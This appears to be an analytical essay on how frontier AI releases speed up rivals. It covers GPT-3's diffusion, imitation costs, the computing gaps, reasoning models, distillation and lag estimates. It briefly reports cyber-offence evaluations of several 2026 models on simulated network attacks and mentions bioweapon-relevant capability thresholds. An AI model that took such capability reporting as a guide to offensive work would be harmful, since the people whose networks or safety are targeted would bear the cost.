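The University of Washington's UW Medicine announced in *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* that the RoseTTAFold team had "largely recreated the performance" of AlphaFold 2. That was generous, because RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3 on a measure of structural similarity that runs from 0 to 100 per cent, as Epoch AI read it from a published chart, against 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI also roughly estimated that RoseTTAFold used about half as much computing power in training. Baek and colleagues suggested that limited hardware, which restricted the size of the models they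 could try, might explain part of the remaining difference in accuracy.

"Our work is really based on their advances," said David Baker, who led the laboratory, as GeekWire reported. However, his group had come second at CASP14 and already used deep learning, so it was unusually well placed to use a few hints. The case shows that a skilled team can come close to the leader's results from an outline in under six months. Nobody knows how long the same team would have needed to find the five ideas unaided, so the case gives a date for *T*₁ but not for *T*₀.

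### How GPT-3 spread

One study did try to estimate both dates. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written by Ben Cottier in late 2022, traces how other developers came to have models like GPT-3. The models are long outdated, but few studies of AI have examined in such detail how much each disclosure helped each follower. Cottier interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts, and warned that many of his estimates were highly uncertain.

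OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. Seven months later DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, but it did not publish a paper on it for another year. Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3 itself, in May 2022. Its accuracy was about 2 per cent lower than GPT-3's on average across 14 benchmarks. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also set out to replicate GPT-3, but by then its largest model had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

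The biggest obstacle for followers was a shortage of computing power, and the second was a shortage of engineers who could train very large models. Developers could get data more cheaply, and most of the necessary ideas were public. The factors that helped most were publicity about what GPT-3 could do, free computing power from sponsors, and open-source software for training large models. The cloud company CoreWeave, for example, gave EleutherAI free computing power, partly to test its own hardware.

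Cottier also estimated how much time particular disclosures saved and how much time their absence cost.

| Information | Follower | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that GPT-3 existed and worked | DeepMind and Google | Six months sooner | 1 to 18 months |
| GPT-3's training settings, which OpenAI published | EleutherAI | One month sooner | 0 to 3 months |
| Open-source training code, which was lacking | EleutherAI | Two months later | 1 to 6 months |
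| Open-source training code, which was lacking | Meta | Two weeks later | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to prepare them, which were lacking | EleutherAI | Four weeks later | 1 to 10 weeks |

The largest effect in the table is on the strongest followers. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data, but they learned from OpenAI's published results that making language models larger brought large and predictable gains. Code and settings mattered more to smaller developers, saving them weeks or a couple of months at a time. Cottier estimated that publishing all of a model's training settings saves only about 8 per cent of the computing cost of replicating it.

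The six-month figure comes closest here to measuring how much publication sped up rivals, but it is a judgement with a wide interval. Cottier also guessed that, had OpenAI not published, another developer would have taken six months to discover either a comparable model or the scaling laws behind it. He gave more of his reasoning in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, where he judged how surprising GPT-3 was by making three estimates of when the field would have expected such a model. Two used the trend in computing power and put the date 25 months and 2 months after GPT-3's publication. The third relied on a researcher's offhand remark and gave 12 months. He weighted them at 30, 50 and 20 per cent and arrived at 11 months, but the estimates vary too widely to support a precise answer.

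Some of DeepMind's work would have happened anyway. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher there, told Cottier that the Gopher team had started scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". So some of the work done in the seven months between GPT-3 and Gopher was already under way when GPT-3 appeared.

The study also shows why one company's secrecy may not last. OpenAI never released the software it used to train GPT-3, but the chip maker Nvidia published a toolkit for the same purpose, Megatron-LM, and OPT-175B and several other large models relied on it. Cottier uses the term "diffusion cascade" for this process, in which other developers publish tools, datasets and smaller models that gradually supply whatever the leader held back. Followers may therefore speed up even if the leader releases nothing further.

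### Knowledge flows in both directions

Leaders can also learn from the companies that copy them, because those companies publish their own methods. In 2024, DeepSeek described two methods that other developers have since adopted. The first, multi-head latent attention, compresses what a model stores about the text it has already processed, so the model needs less memory to run. The second, GRPO, is the form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1. A leader with ten times as many chips can use both methods and test them on larger models.

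DeepSeek in turn relied heavily on others' methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 17 innovations in the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 and attributes five to DeepSeek. Developers tend to cite their own work, so the share from elsewhere may be higher than 12 out of 17.

DeepSeek's Chinese competitors may also be building on its open-weight models. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*, an article in the newsletter AI Proem, draws on conversations in early 2026 with people at AI companies in Beijing. One source said that Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 on DeepSeek V3, and that Zhipu AI (also known as Z.AI) built GLM-5 on V3.2. Another said people at their company believed that months of experiments could turn out worse than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. The article marks the claims about the two models as unverified.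 Nvidia's documentation describes K2.5 as Moonshot's own K2 model trained further on about 15 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek may have contributed the design but not the weights.

If the account is even partly right, an American leader's release can help companies that never used it release their own models sooner. If the release helps DeepSeek finish two months sooner, it also helps the companies waiting for DeepSeek. By the same reasoning, other Chinese companies would also gain from a breakthrough that DeepSeek made without help from an American release.

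AI Proem also describes rivals buying training data from the leader's suppliers. According to its sources, an American company might pay about 10 million dollars for a set of expert-labelled data that the vendor may not resell for one or two months. Chinese companies then allegedly buy part of the same data for 1 to 2 million. Their lag would depend on the exclusivity period and the length of a training run, so the leader could lengthen it by negotiating longer exclusivity, without changing its release date.

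### What imitation costs in other industries

Economists have measured how much cheaper and faster it is to copy a product than to invent it. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner collected data from American firms on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms supplied detailed estimates for the other 14. The costs covered everything from applied research to factories and marketing.

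Edwin Mansfield summarised the results in a later survey, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. On average, imitating a product cost about 65 per cent as much as inventing it and took about 70 per cent as long, but the figures varied widely. For about half the products, the imitator needed either less than 40 per cent of the innovator's time or more time than the innovator had taken. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had know-how that its patents did not reveal.

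The time ratio can be turned into an advancement. If the leader needed *D* months from first research to launch, and imitators take a fraction *r* of that, then a rival that starts work on the day of the release saves

*D* − *rD* = (1 − *r*)*D*

months compared with a rival that starts on the same day without help. With *D* = 20 and *r* = 0.7, the advancement is six months. At *r* = 0.4 it would be twelve, and at *r* = 1 it would be zero. Most serious AI rivals are already well into their own projects when the leader releases, so less work remains for the copying to shorten. A rival that would have finished alone in four months can't gain more than four.

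In Mansfield's data, competitors imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years, and firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by only 11 per cent. For two unpatented products, firms thought a patent would have made copying cheaper and faster, because the innovator would have had to disclose secret information.

A published method lets an AI developer skip some experiments, but it must still pay for the computing power for its own final training run, just as an imitator in any industry must pay for its own factory. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent 49 million dollars on computing power for GPT-3, including experiments, and Meta 6 million on OPT-175B, about 12 per cent as much. Most of the difference probably came from Meta's better chips, which were up to six times as efficient. If they cut the cost sixfold, Meta would have spent around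 73 per cent as much as OpenAI on equal hardware. That is close to Mansfield's average, but the estimates are too rough for the match to mean much.

### Why copied methods do not close a tenfold gap in computing power

These rivals often have far fewer chips than the leader. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for a gap of that size.

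A developer's training results depend on its effective computing power, which is its actual computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If the leader has ten times as many chips as a rival and both use the same methods, the leader still has ten times the effective computing power. To catch up, the rival would need methods ten times as efficient as the leader's, and copying can at most make them equally efficient.

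Epoch AI adds practical reasons why copying helps rivals only so much. A rival that understood a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader moved further ahead. It would also have to work out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed that cost, though how much more they would have spent without copying is unknown. Economists find large benefits from competitors' research, but not tenfold ones. In one estimate that Epoch AI cites, a 10 per cent rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology raises a firm's market value by 2 to 3 per cent. Researchers also move to the companies with the most chips, as well as away from them.

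Copying may still let a rival arrive earlier even if it doesn't close the gap. If methods improve threefold a year and the computing power used for the largest models grows fivefold, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, effective computing power grows fifteenfold a year. A tenfold gap in computing power then puts a rival roughly ten months behind, because log 10 / log 15 is 0.85 of a year. A rival that was also a full year behind on methods would face a thirtyfold gap, or about fifteen months. Copying all the leader's methods would cut its delay from fifteen months to about ten. The calculation assumes that the rival's computing power grows as fast as the leader's.

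In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their results support the view that computing power matters most at the frontier. It accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance. Over the period, the computing power used for the top model grew about 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry made computing power only 7.5 times as effective. Their estimates of computing power, based on a model's size and the amount of training text, leave out much of the reinforcement learning that has since become important.

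Some methods evidently do not spread quickly from the leader to every rival. Differences between companies explained 14 to 18 per cent of the variation in performance, and among smaller models some developers used computing power up to 61 times as efficiently as others. But Mertens and colleagues count the use of teacher models among these company-specific advantages, so part of the difference may come from distillation.

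Their findings are less reassuring about fixed levels of ability, and a safety threshold is a fixed level. The computing power that major developers needed to reach a modest score on the same test fell 50-fold in about two years, with shared methods and company-specific ones contributing about equally. A rival's model could help with a biological weapon once it reaches the level at which the leader's earlier model became dangerous, even if it trails the leader's newest model. If methods improve threefold a year, a rival with a tenth of the chips that the earlier model required would reach that level in just over two years without buying any more. Published methods shorten that wait for every developer.

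### What a leader can still withhold

A leader can withhold its training settings, code, data recipes and newest techniques, and it can delay what it publishes. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, partly to delay wide access to powerful models. He thinks both delays slowed other developers significantly, but does not estimate by how much.

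How long a secret method stays useful depends on how soon someone else discovers it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some methods to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. They also point out that secrecy has drawbacks. Securing a model's weights means guarding a file, but a method exists in code, documents and people's memories, so protecting it means limiting which colleagues can discuss it. At the strictest levels, a company would have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication, which would slow its own work. Withholding a method can also prevent outside researchers from putting it to beneficial use.

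Much of the essential knowledge has already spread too widely for anyone to withdraw, including the transformer, the scaling laws, training on human feedback, DeepSeek's recipe for reasoning models, and every open-weight model that people have downloaded. Rivals would keep all of this even if the leader stopped publishing, so it doesn't count towards how much the leader's next release advances them. Only what the release newly discloses counts, and if the company no longer publishes its methods, that may be little more than what outsiders can work out from the product.

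## Learning from a release that a capability is possible

Releasing a model shows rivals that its capabilities are achievable, even if the leader keeps its methods secret and blocks every attempt to distil the model. Rivals still have to work out how to build those capabilities, but they can now put money and staff into research that had looked too risky. Knowing that a capability is achievable helps them less than having the model's outputs or the leader's methods would, but the leader has the least control over it.

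Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect. Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy did it 46 days later. In the popular version of the story, Bannister's run convinced other runners that they could do it too. Landy had been within about two seconds of four minutes since 1952, though, so he might have succeeded that summer anyway. Similarly, an AI company that matches a rival's new capability might have developed it without seeing the rival's release.

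### How a demonstration changes a funding decision

Suppose a research programme costs 100 and pays 300 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A company that puts the chance of success at 20 per cent expects a return of 0.2 × 300 = 60, less than the cost, so it does not fund the programme. Then the leader demonstrates the capability. The company now puts the chance at 90 per cent, expects 270, and goes ahead, although it has learned nothing about how to build the model. The remaining 10 per cent is the chance that the company lacks the skill or the chips to do what the leader did.

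A company expects the programme to break even if it puts the chance of success at one third. A company that already put the chance at 50 per cent would have expected 150 and started without the demonstration, so the leader's release would not have affected its decision. For the company that began at 20 per cent, the time saved depends on when its estimate would have passed one third without the demonstration. If its own small experiments would have persuaded it eight months later, the demonstration lets it start eight months earlier.

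A demonstration also lowers the cost of matching a capability if it reveals which approach worked. Suppose five approaches look equally promising, each costs 100 to try, and only one works. A company that tries them in turn will spend 300 on average before it succeeds, while a company that knows the right one will spend 100. Chinese AI researchers and investors who met in January 2025 estimated a larger saving. According to a summary of the meeting translated in *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), they thought followers need about a tenth of the computing power because they can aim from the start for "proven end states".

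A demonstration can also discourage a rival. If coming second cuts the payoff from 300 to 110, a company that is 90 per cent sure the capability is possible expects a return of 99 and stays out.

### OpenAI's o1 and the models that followed

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. Before answering, o1 writes out a long "chain of thought" in which it tries approaches, corrects mistakes and starts again. On the AIME mathematics contest, o1 solved 74.4 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o. Customers could use only an early version, o1-preview, which solved 44.6 per cent.

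OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported the model's scores and also said that the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to use its chain of thought. It added that performance kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think. Rivals could infer which approach had worked and that spending more on it would bring further gains.

OpenAI did not publish o1's algorithm or training data. It also hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary, citing user experience, its wish to monitor the model's reasoning, and "competitive advantage". Willison took the last reason to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training on o1's reasoning (*Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*).

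Several rivals were already working on similar ideas. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a newsletter article about the launch, Anthropic was having Claude write some of its thinking in a form hidden from users. Ramirez-Camara reported that Google DeepMind was also pursuing models that take more time to reason. In April 2024, DeepSeek released a mathematics model trained by reinforcement learning.

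Chinese reasoning models appeared within months. LongPort, an investment platform, described Moonshot's third reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, as level with the full o1.

| Date | Event | Time since o1's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI announces o1 and releases o1-preview | |
| November 2024 | Moonshot releases k0-math, for mathematics | About 2 months |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek releases a preview of R1 | 10 weeks |
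| December 2024 | Moonshot releases k1, for reasoning about images | About 3 months |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, and Moonshot releases k1.5 | About 4 months |

By late November 2024, Huang, Zou and colleagues were writing in *O1 Replication Journey* that o1 had "catalyzed a race" to replicate it. They first tried tree search, having a model explore many branching solutions, and turned selected paths, including mistakes, into training examples. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without such examples, by rewarding it for correct answers and for following a set format. This was closer to the large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had described when it announced o1.

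In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, including AIME, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

### What the computing estimates imply

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. It puts o1 at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times as many, but calls this figure a speculative guess. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later stages of training used relatively little computing power.

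If the later stages were cheap, nearly all of the tenfold difference comes from the two base models. OpenAI's announcement contained nothing about how to train a base model efficiently, so the difference does not measure what DeepSeek saved by going second.

DeepSeek's reasoning stage cost much less than pre-training its base model. Epoch AI first estimated that the stage took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1 million dollars, roughly a fifth of the pre-training cost. DeepSeek later put the cost at 294,000 dollars, on top of about 6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

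This is a puzzle for the funding example, because a well-funded company might try a one-million-dollar experiment even if it thought success unlikely. Perhaps cheaper experiments were misleading, since DeepSeek's early attempts with much smaller models had failed. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati gave a reason for such failures. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to prefer a correct answer if the base model already ranks that answer among its most likely guesses. A weak base model may not. A team that had seen the small models fail could reasonably have given up if it had never heard of o1, but knowing about o1 would have given it a reason to try again on a larger scale. This is conjecture about DeepSeek's thinking, but it shows how a demonstration could matter even when the decisive experiment is cheap.

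News that reasoning models work is of little use to a company without a strong base model and thousands of chips. Participants in the January 2025 meeting thought a team with only 100 chips was unlikely to get meaningful results, and that DeepSeek had 10,000 older Nvidia chips and possibly 3,000 newer ones. Learning that a capability is possible therefore probably helps large developers most, while distillation helps small ones most. This fits Cottier's estimates for GPT-3, in which DeepMind and Google saved the most.

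### OpenAI's accusation about its outputs

OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had relied on more than the news that o1 worked. Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) reports that the company was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". Data Center Dynamics cited a Bloomberg report that Microsoft's security researchers had seen large amounts of data leave through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024 and believed DeepSeek was behind them. OpenAI had not provided proof.

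This accusation concerns the outputs channel, and whether it is true doesn't affect whether o1's success encouraged DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, R1-Zero was trained without worked examples of reasoning, from OpenAI or anyone else, beyond what the base model had picked up from the web. It still came within two points of R1 on AIME, although only R1 went through further stages that used written examples, so copied examples can't have been essential to R1's mathematics. They could have mattered more elsewhere, because *DeepSeek-R1* reports that scores rose from 46.6 for R1-Zero to 83.3 for R1 on a test of following instructions, and from 50.0 to 65.9 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

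Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, told Scientific American that he couldn't completely rule out that DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's examples. But judging by other laboratories' attempts to replicate the model, he thought DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without them.

Other developers could certainly learn from o1's outputs. Huang and colleagues, the Shanghai Jiao Tong University team whose paper Reuters included in its review, also fine-tuned a Qwen mathematics model on tens of thousands of samples obtained from o1. The fine-tuned model solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for the smaller o1-mini. Its one-problem lead over o1-preview means little, but the team had roughly matched o1-preview on this test in about ten weeks, even though OpenAI hid o1's reasoning.

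An analyst can count both channels, training on o1's outputs and learning that its capability is possible, together when measuring the total effect of its release, but has to separate them to judge whether tighter access controls would have slowed the followers. Such controls could have prevented Huang and colleagues from building their model, but probably would not have stopped DeepSeek from training R1-Zero.

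### How rivals reacted to ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already knew that such a chatbot was possible, because it had its own, LaMDA, and its researchers had developed the underlying technology. Yet within weeks, Grant and Metz reported in the *New York Times* that Google's management had declared a "code red". Chief executive Sundar Pichai redirected many groups, and Google reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI products. Pichai later said that he had not used the phrase, but he did not deny that someone had (Fortune, 2023).

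Google also asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help, according to Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*. The Decoder cited a Bloomberg report that Google planned, within months, to add generative AI to all its major services with more than a billion users.

Google learned from ChatGPT that the public wanted a chatbot despite its flaws, and that a competitor was willing to supply one. Google had reasons to hesitate. Grant and Metz pointed out that chatbots were poorly suited to digital advertising, which brought in over 80 per cent of the company's revenue, and that false or offensive answers could damage its brand.

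The funding example can represent this by changing the payoff instead of the belief. Suppose Google is certain that a chatbot will work. The chatbot costs 100 to build and earns 300, but takes 250 from the search business. Google would gain only 50 in revenue, less than the cost, so it holds back. Once a competitor's chatbot would take the same 250 whatever Google does, Google's own chatbot adds the full 300, and Google builds it.

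A release can therefore bring forward a rival's launch even if the rival already has the capability. It may also affect the rival's safeguards against misuse. Google moved some staff out of Trust and Safety, which deals with abuse and harmful content. If such moves weaken safeguards, the leader's release makes the rival's model available earlier and more dangerous in each month it is available.

Leaders also react to followers. After R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the competition "invigorating" and said the company would speed up some releases, according to The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI*. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman declared his own "code red" in December 2025 as Google's Gemini gained ground, and promised to release a new reasoning model the following week. Such statements are only weak evidence of how much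 sooner a product arrives, since the company may have been about to launch it anyway.

### Simultaneous discovery

Moonshot submitted *Kimi k1.5* (2025), its report on training a model with large-scale reinforcement learning, on 22 January 2025, the same month that DeepSeek published its paper on R1. OpenAI's announcement of o1 may have led both companies to take this approach. Or strong base models, enough chips and published reinforcement learning methods may have made the next step obvious to many developers, and OpenAI took it first. The dates are consistent with either explanation.

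The closeness of the dates is evidence against pure coincidence. If three rivals had each finished at an independent, random time in the two years after o1, the chance of all three finishing in the first four months would be (4/24)³, or 1 in 216. But shared causes such as better chips would also bring the dates closer together, and those causes would have existed even if OpenAI had not released o1.

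Even a very short lag between one company's announcement and a rival's version is hard to interpret. Epoch AI repeats a word-of-mouth account that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models about two weeks after o1's announcement, which could mean that the method was easy to copy or that Anthropic had nearly finished its own version. Announcement and release dates are also unreliable evidence of when a company first had a capability. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, and Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025.

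Companies' internal records would be better evidence. If a rival moved staff and chips to reasoning models in the weeks after o1's announcement on 12 September 2024, the announcement probably influenced that decision. If the rival had already moved them, the announcement made less difference.

### Why restricting access does not close this channel

A leader can limit distillation by checking who its customers are, capping how much they use the model, or giving access only to a few trusted organisations. Rivals still learn that the capability exists from the announcement. For example, they could do so when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, even though it offered the model only to selected organisations.

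Rivals that cannot test a model may doubt the leader's claims. In the funding example, they might raise their belief from 20 per cent to only 50 instead of 90. They would still fund the programme, because its expected return would be 150 on a cost of 100. An announcement that a model is too dangerous to sell may be unusually convincing, because the leader gives up revenue by holding it back. Rivals also keep what they have learned if the leader later withdraws access.

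Before launching GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI considered the risk that the launch would speed up the wider field. It called this "acceleration risk" in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and gave it as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch. It also recruited expert forecasters to predict how different ways of launching would affect other developers. They expected that a further six-month delay and quieter communications would both reduce acceleration. OpenAI described its forecasting as experimental, and added that recent launches had shown the limits of quiet communications, particularly when a capability is new and people can use it.

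Keeping quiet would therefore work best if the leader also withheld access, but few companies could do both for long. They need to show their models to attract customers and investors, and competitors' launches pressure them to respond. Participants in the January 2025 meeting thought that OpenAI and others might have been hiding their best models and might no longer be able to after DeepSeek's release.

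## How much rivals would have built without the leader

Researchers can measure only the lag, the time between a leader's model and a comparable one from a rival. To work out the advancement, they must also estimate how long the lag would have been without the leader's release.

### How far behind rivals are

Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and adjusts for the difficulty of each. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported the results of a similar index for cybersecurity.

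Other sources measure the lag differently. For each open-weight model, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the time from the first day a closed model on public sale had reached its score to the day the open-weight model became available, using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses hacking tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran itself. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which are private so that developers cannot see the questions.

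| Who lags | What the test covers | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | General ability | Epoch AI | 7 |
| Open-weight models, average since January 2026 | General ability | Epoch AI | 4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | General ability | Raschka | 3 |
| Open-weight models | Length of tasks | Mozilla | 4.4 |
| Open-weight models | Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 |
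| Open-weight models | Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | AISI | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | Barry | 6 to 7 |

The choice of benchmark accounts for much of the spread. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares Moonshot's Kimi K3 with American models on two indexes. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of Artificial Analysis's index, and developers can train directly for such tasks. They can't train directly for questions they have never seen, which probably explains the longer lags on private benchmarks.

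Public release dates also distort the figures. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, so a lag counted from the announcement is too short by at least that much. A lag also grows every day until the rival releases a new model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

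Most published lags measure how long ago the leader had the ability that the rival has now. A company deciding whether to release needs to know how long the rival will take to match the leader's newest model, which can be much longer. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview's general score in late December, 8.6 months after Anthropic announced the model.

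### Why a steady lag fits both explanations

Lags have varied, but followers have neither caught up nor fallen far behind. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that open models had always been 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones, and found this stability remarkable given their developers' far smaller budgets. Dependence on the leader's work could explain it, but so could computing power. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the capability gap between American and Chinese companies hasn't changed much because the gap in their computing power hasn't either.

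A rival's lag behind the leader is not enough to show how much it would have built without the leader. A hypothetical Rival A learns nothing from the leader and has about a quarter of its effective computing power. If both grow fifteenfold a year, the rate used earlier for copied methods, A is always six months behind, because computing power roughly quadruples in half a year. Rival B copies everything and takes six months to collect the leader's outputs, train on them and launch a model, so it is also always six months behind.

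A and B would behave differently if the leader stopped for a year. A would catch up after six months and then take the lead, while B would reach the leader's last model and have nothing left to copy. They would also differ if the leader made a sudden jump by a method that was easy to copy, since B would match it in six months and A would need longer. Real rivals are mixtures of A and B, so the useful evidence comes from times when the leader's pace, or the rival's access to the leader's models, changed.

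### Progress predicted from a rival's own chips

One can estimate how far behind a rival should be, given its chips, and compare that with its actual lag. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the US since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. With equally good methods and fifteenfold growth a year, that 7.2-fold gap would put China log 7.2 / log 15 = 0.73 years behind, or just under nine months. A tenfold gap would mean a lag of about ten months.

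The observed lag on general indexes is four to seven months, so followers catch up roughly two to six months sooner than expected from their chips. That difference is a crude estimate of what they gain from the leaders' outputs and from knowing what to aim for. It excludes any gain from copied methods, because the calculation assumes both sides have the same methods.

On private benchmarks, however, the lag is 8 to 10 months, about what we would expect from the chips. So whether followers look dependent depends on which benchmarks best reflect real ability. National shares of computing power are also a poor guide to what one company can use, because Chinese developers can rent chips abroad and American chips serve many customers besides the leading AI companies.

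The speed of progress is a second version of the same test. scaling01 found that, since some time between August and October 2025, Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index, despite having less computing power. Mozilla found that the length of tasks that open models can handle doubled every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. Distillation is one possible reason, but scaling01 lists others. Following is easier than leading, the abilities in the index are popular training targets, and the comparison selected the two fastest-growing Chinese companies. Progress also looks slower than it is near the top of a bounded scale, but correcting for this did not remove the pattern.

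Better evidence may be coming. American companies are building very large data centres while export controls limit Chinese companies' access to chips, and Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap in computing power in the near term. If that gap grows while the lag on private tests stays the same, followers are getting help from another source. Tang Jie, chief executive of Z.AI, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

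### Cut-offs, leads and near-ties

The direct test would be to cut off a rival's access to the leader's models and see how its next model turns out, but no clean case exists. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within days of its launch in June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. That interruption lasted under three weeks, while Epoch AI allows roughly three months for a training run, and rivals could still use earlier Claude models.

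A longer cut-off would also be hard to interpret. If the follower still released its next model on time, it might just have used a substitute, such as another company's model or outputs it had already saved. A delay would be more informative, provided nothing else went wrong in the same months, such as a chip shortage.

Followers sometimes beat the leader on particular tests. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating Fable 5. Kimi K3 came first on WebDev Arena, where people compare web pages that models have built. A company can't copy an ability from a teacher model that is worse at it, so these results are evidence that the followers have skill of their own. They are weaker evidence that the followers would have reached their starting point alone, because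 a student model can overtake its teacher.

Timing is better evidence for the top companies. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166 points on Epoch AI's index, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 shared first place with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A rival that matches a new model within a few weeks can't have trained its own from scratch on that model's outputs. Either it was already building something similar or it made a quick late adjustment to a model that was nearly as good. It may still have relied partly on the previous generation's releases.

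### Claude Mythos Preview as a natural experiment

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. On 9 June, the company put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. For the two months in between, rivals knew that the capability existed but had no ordinary way to train on Mythos Preview's outputs. This came close to a natural experiment, in which events happen to separate causes that a researcher would want to separate.

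The first measurement came from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs.

AISI, its American counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and Anthropic have since examined rivals' models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's findings.

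| Rival model | When | Testers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | AISI result on 30 April, 23 days after the announcement | AISI | Completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | June | AISI, CAISI | Similar to Claude models from November 2025 and February 2026; stalled after step 11 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Mid-July, just over 3 months | AISI and CAISI together | Completed The Last Ones, but built no full exploit in 41 attempts on a harder test |
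| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) | 14 August, just over 4 months | Anthropic, CAISI | Near Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests |

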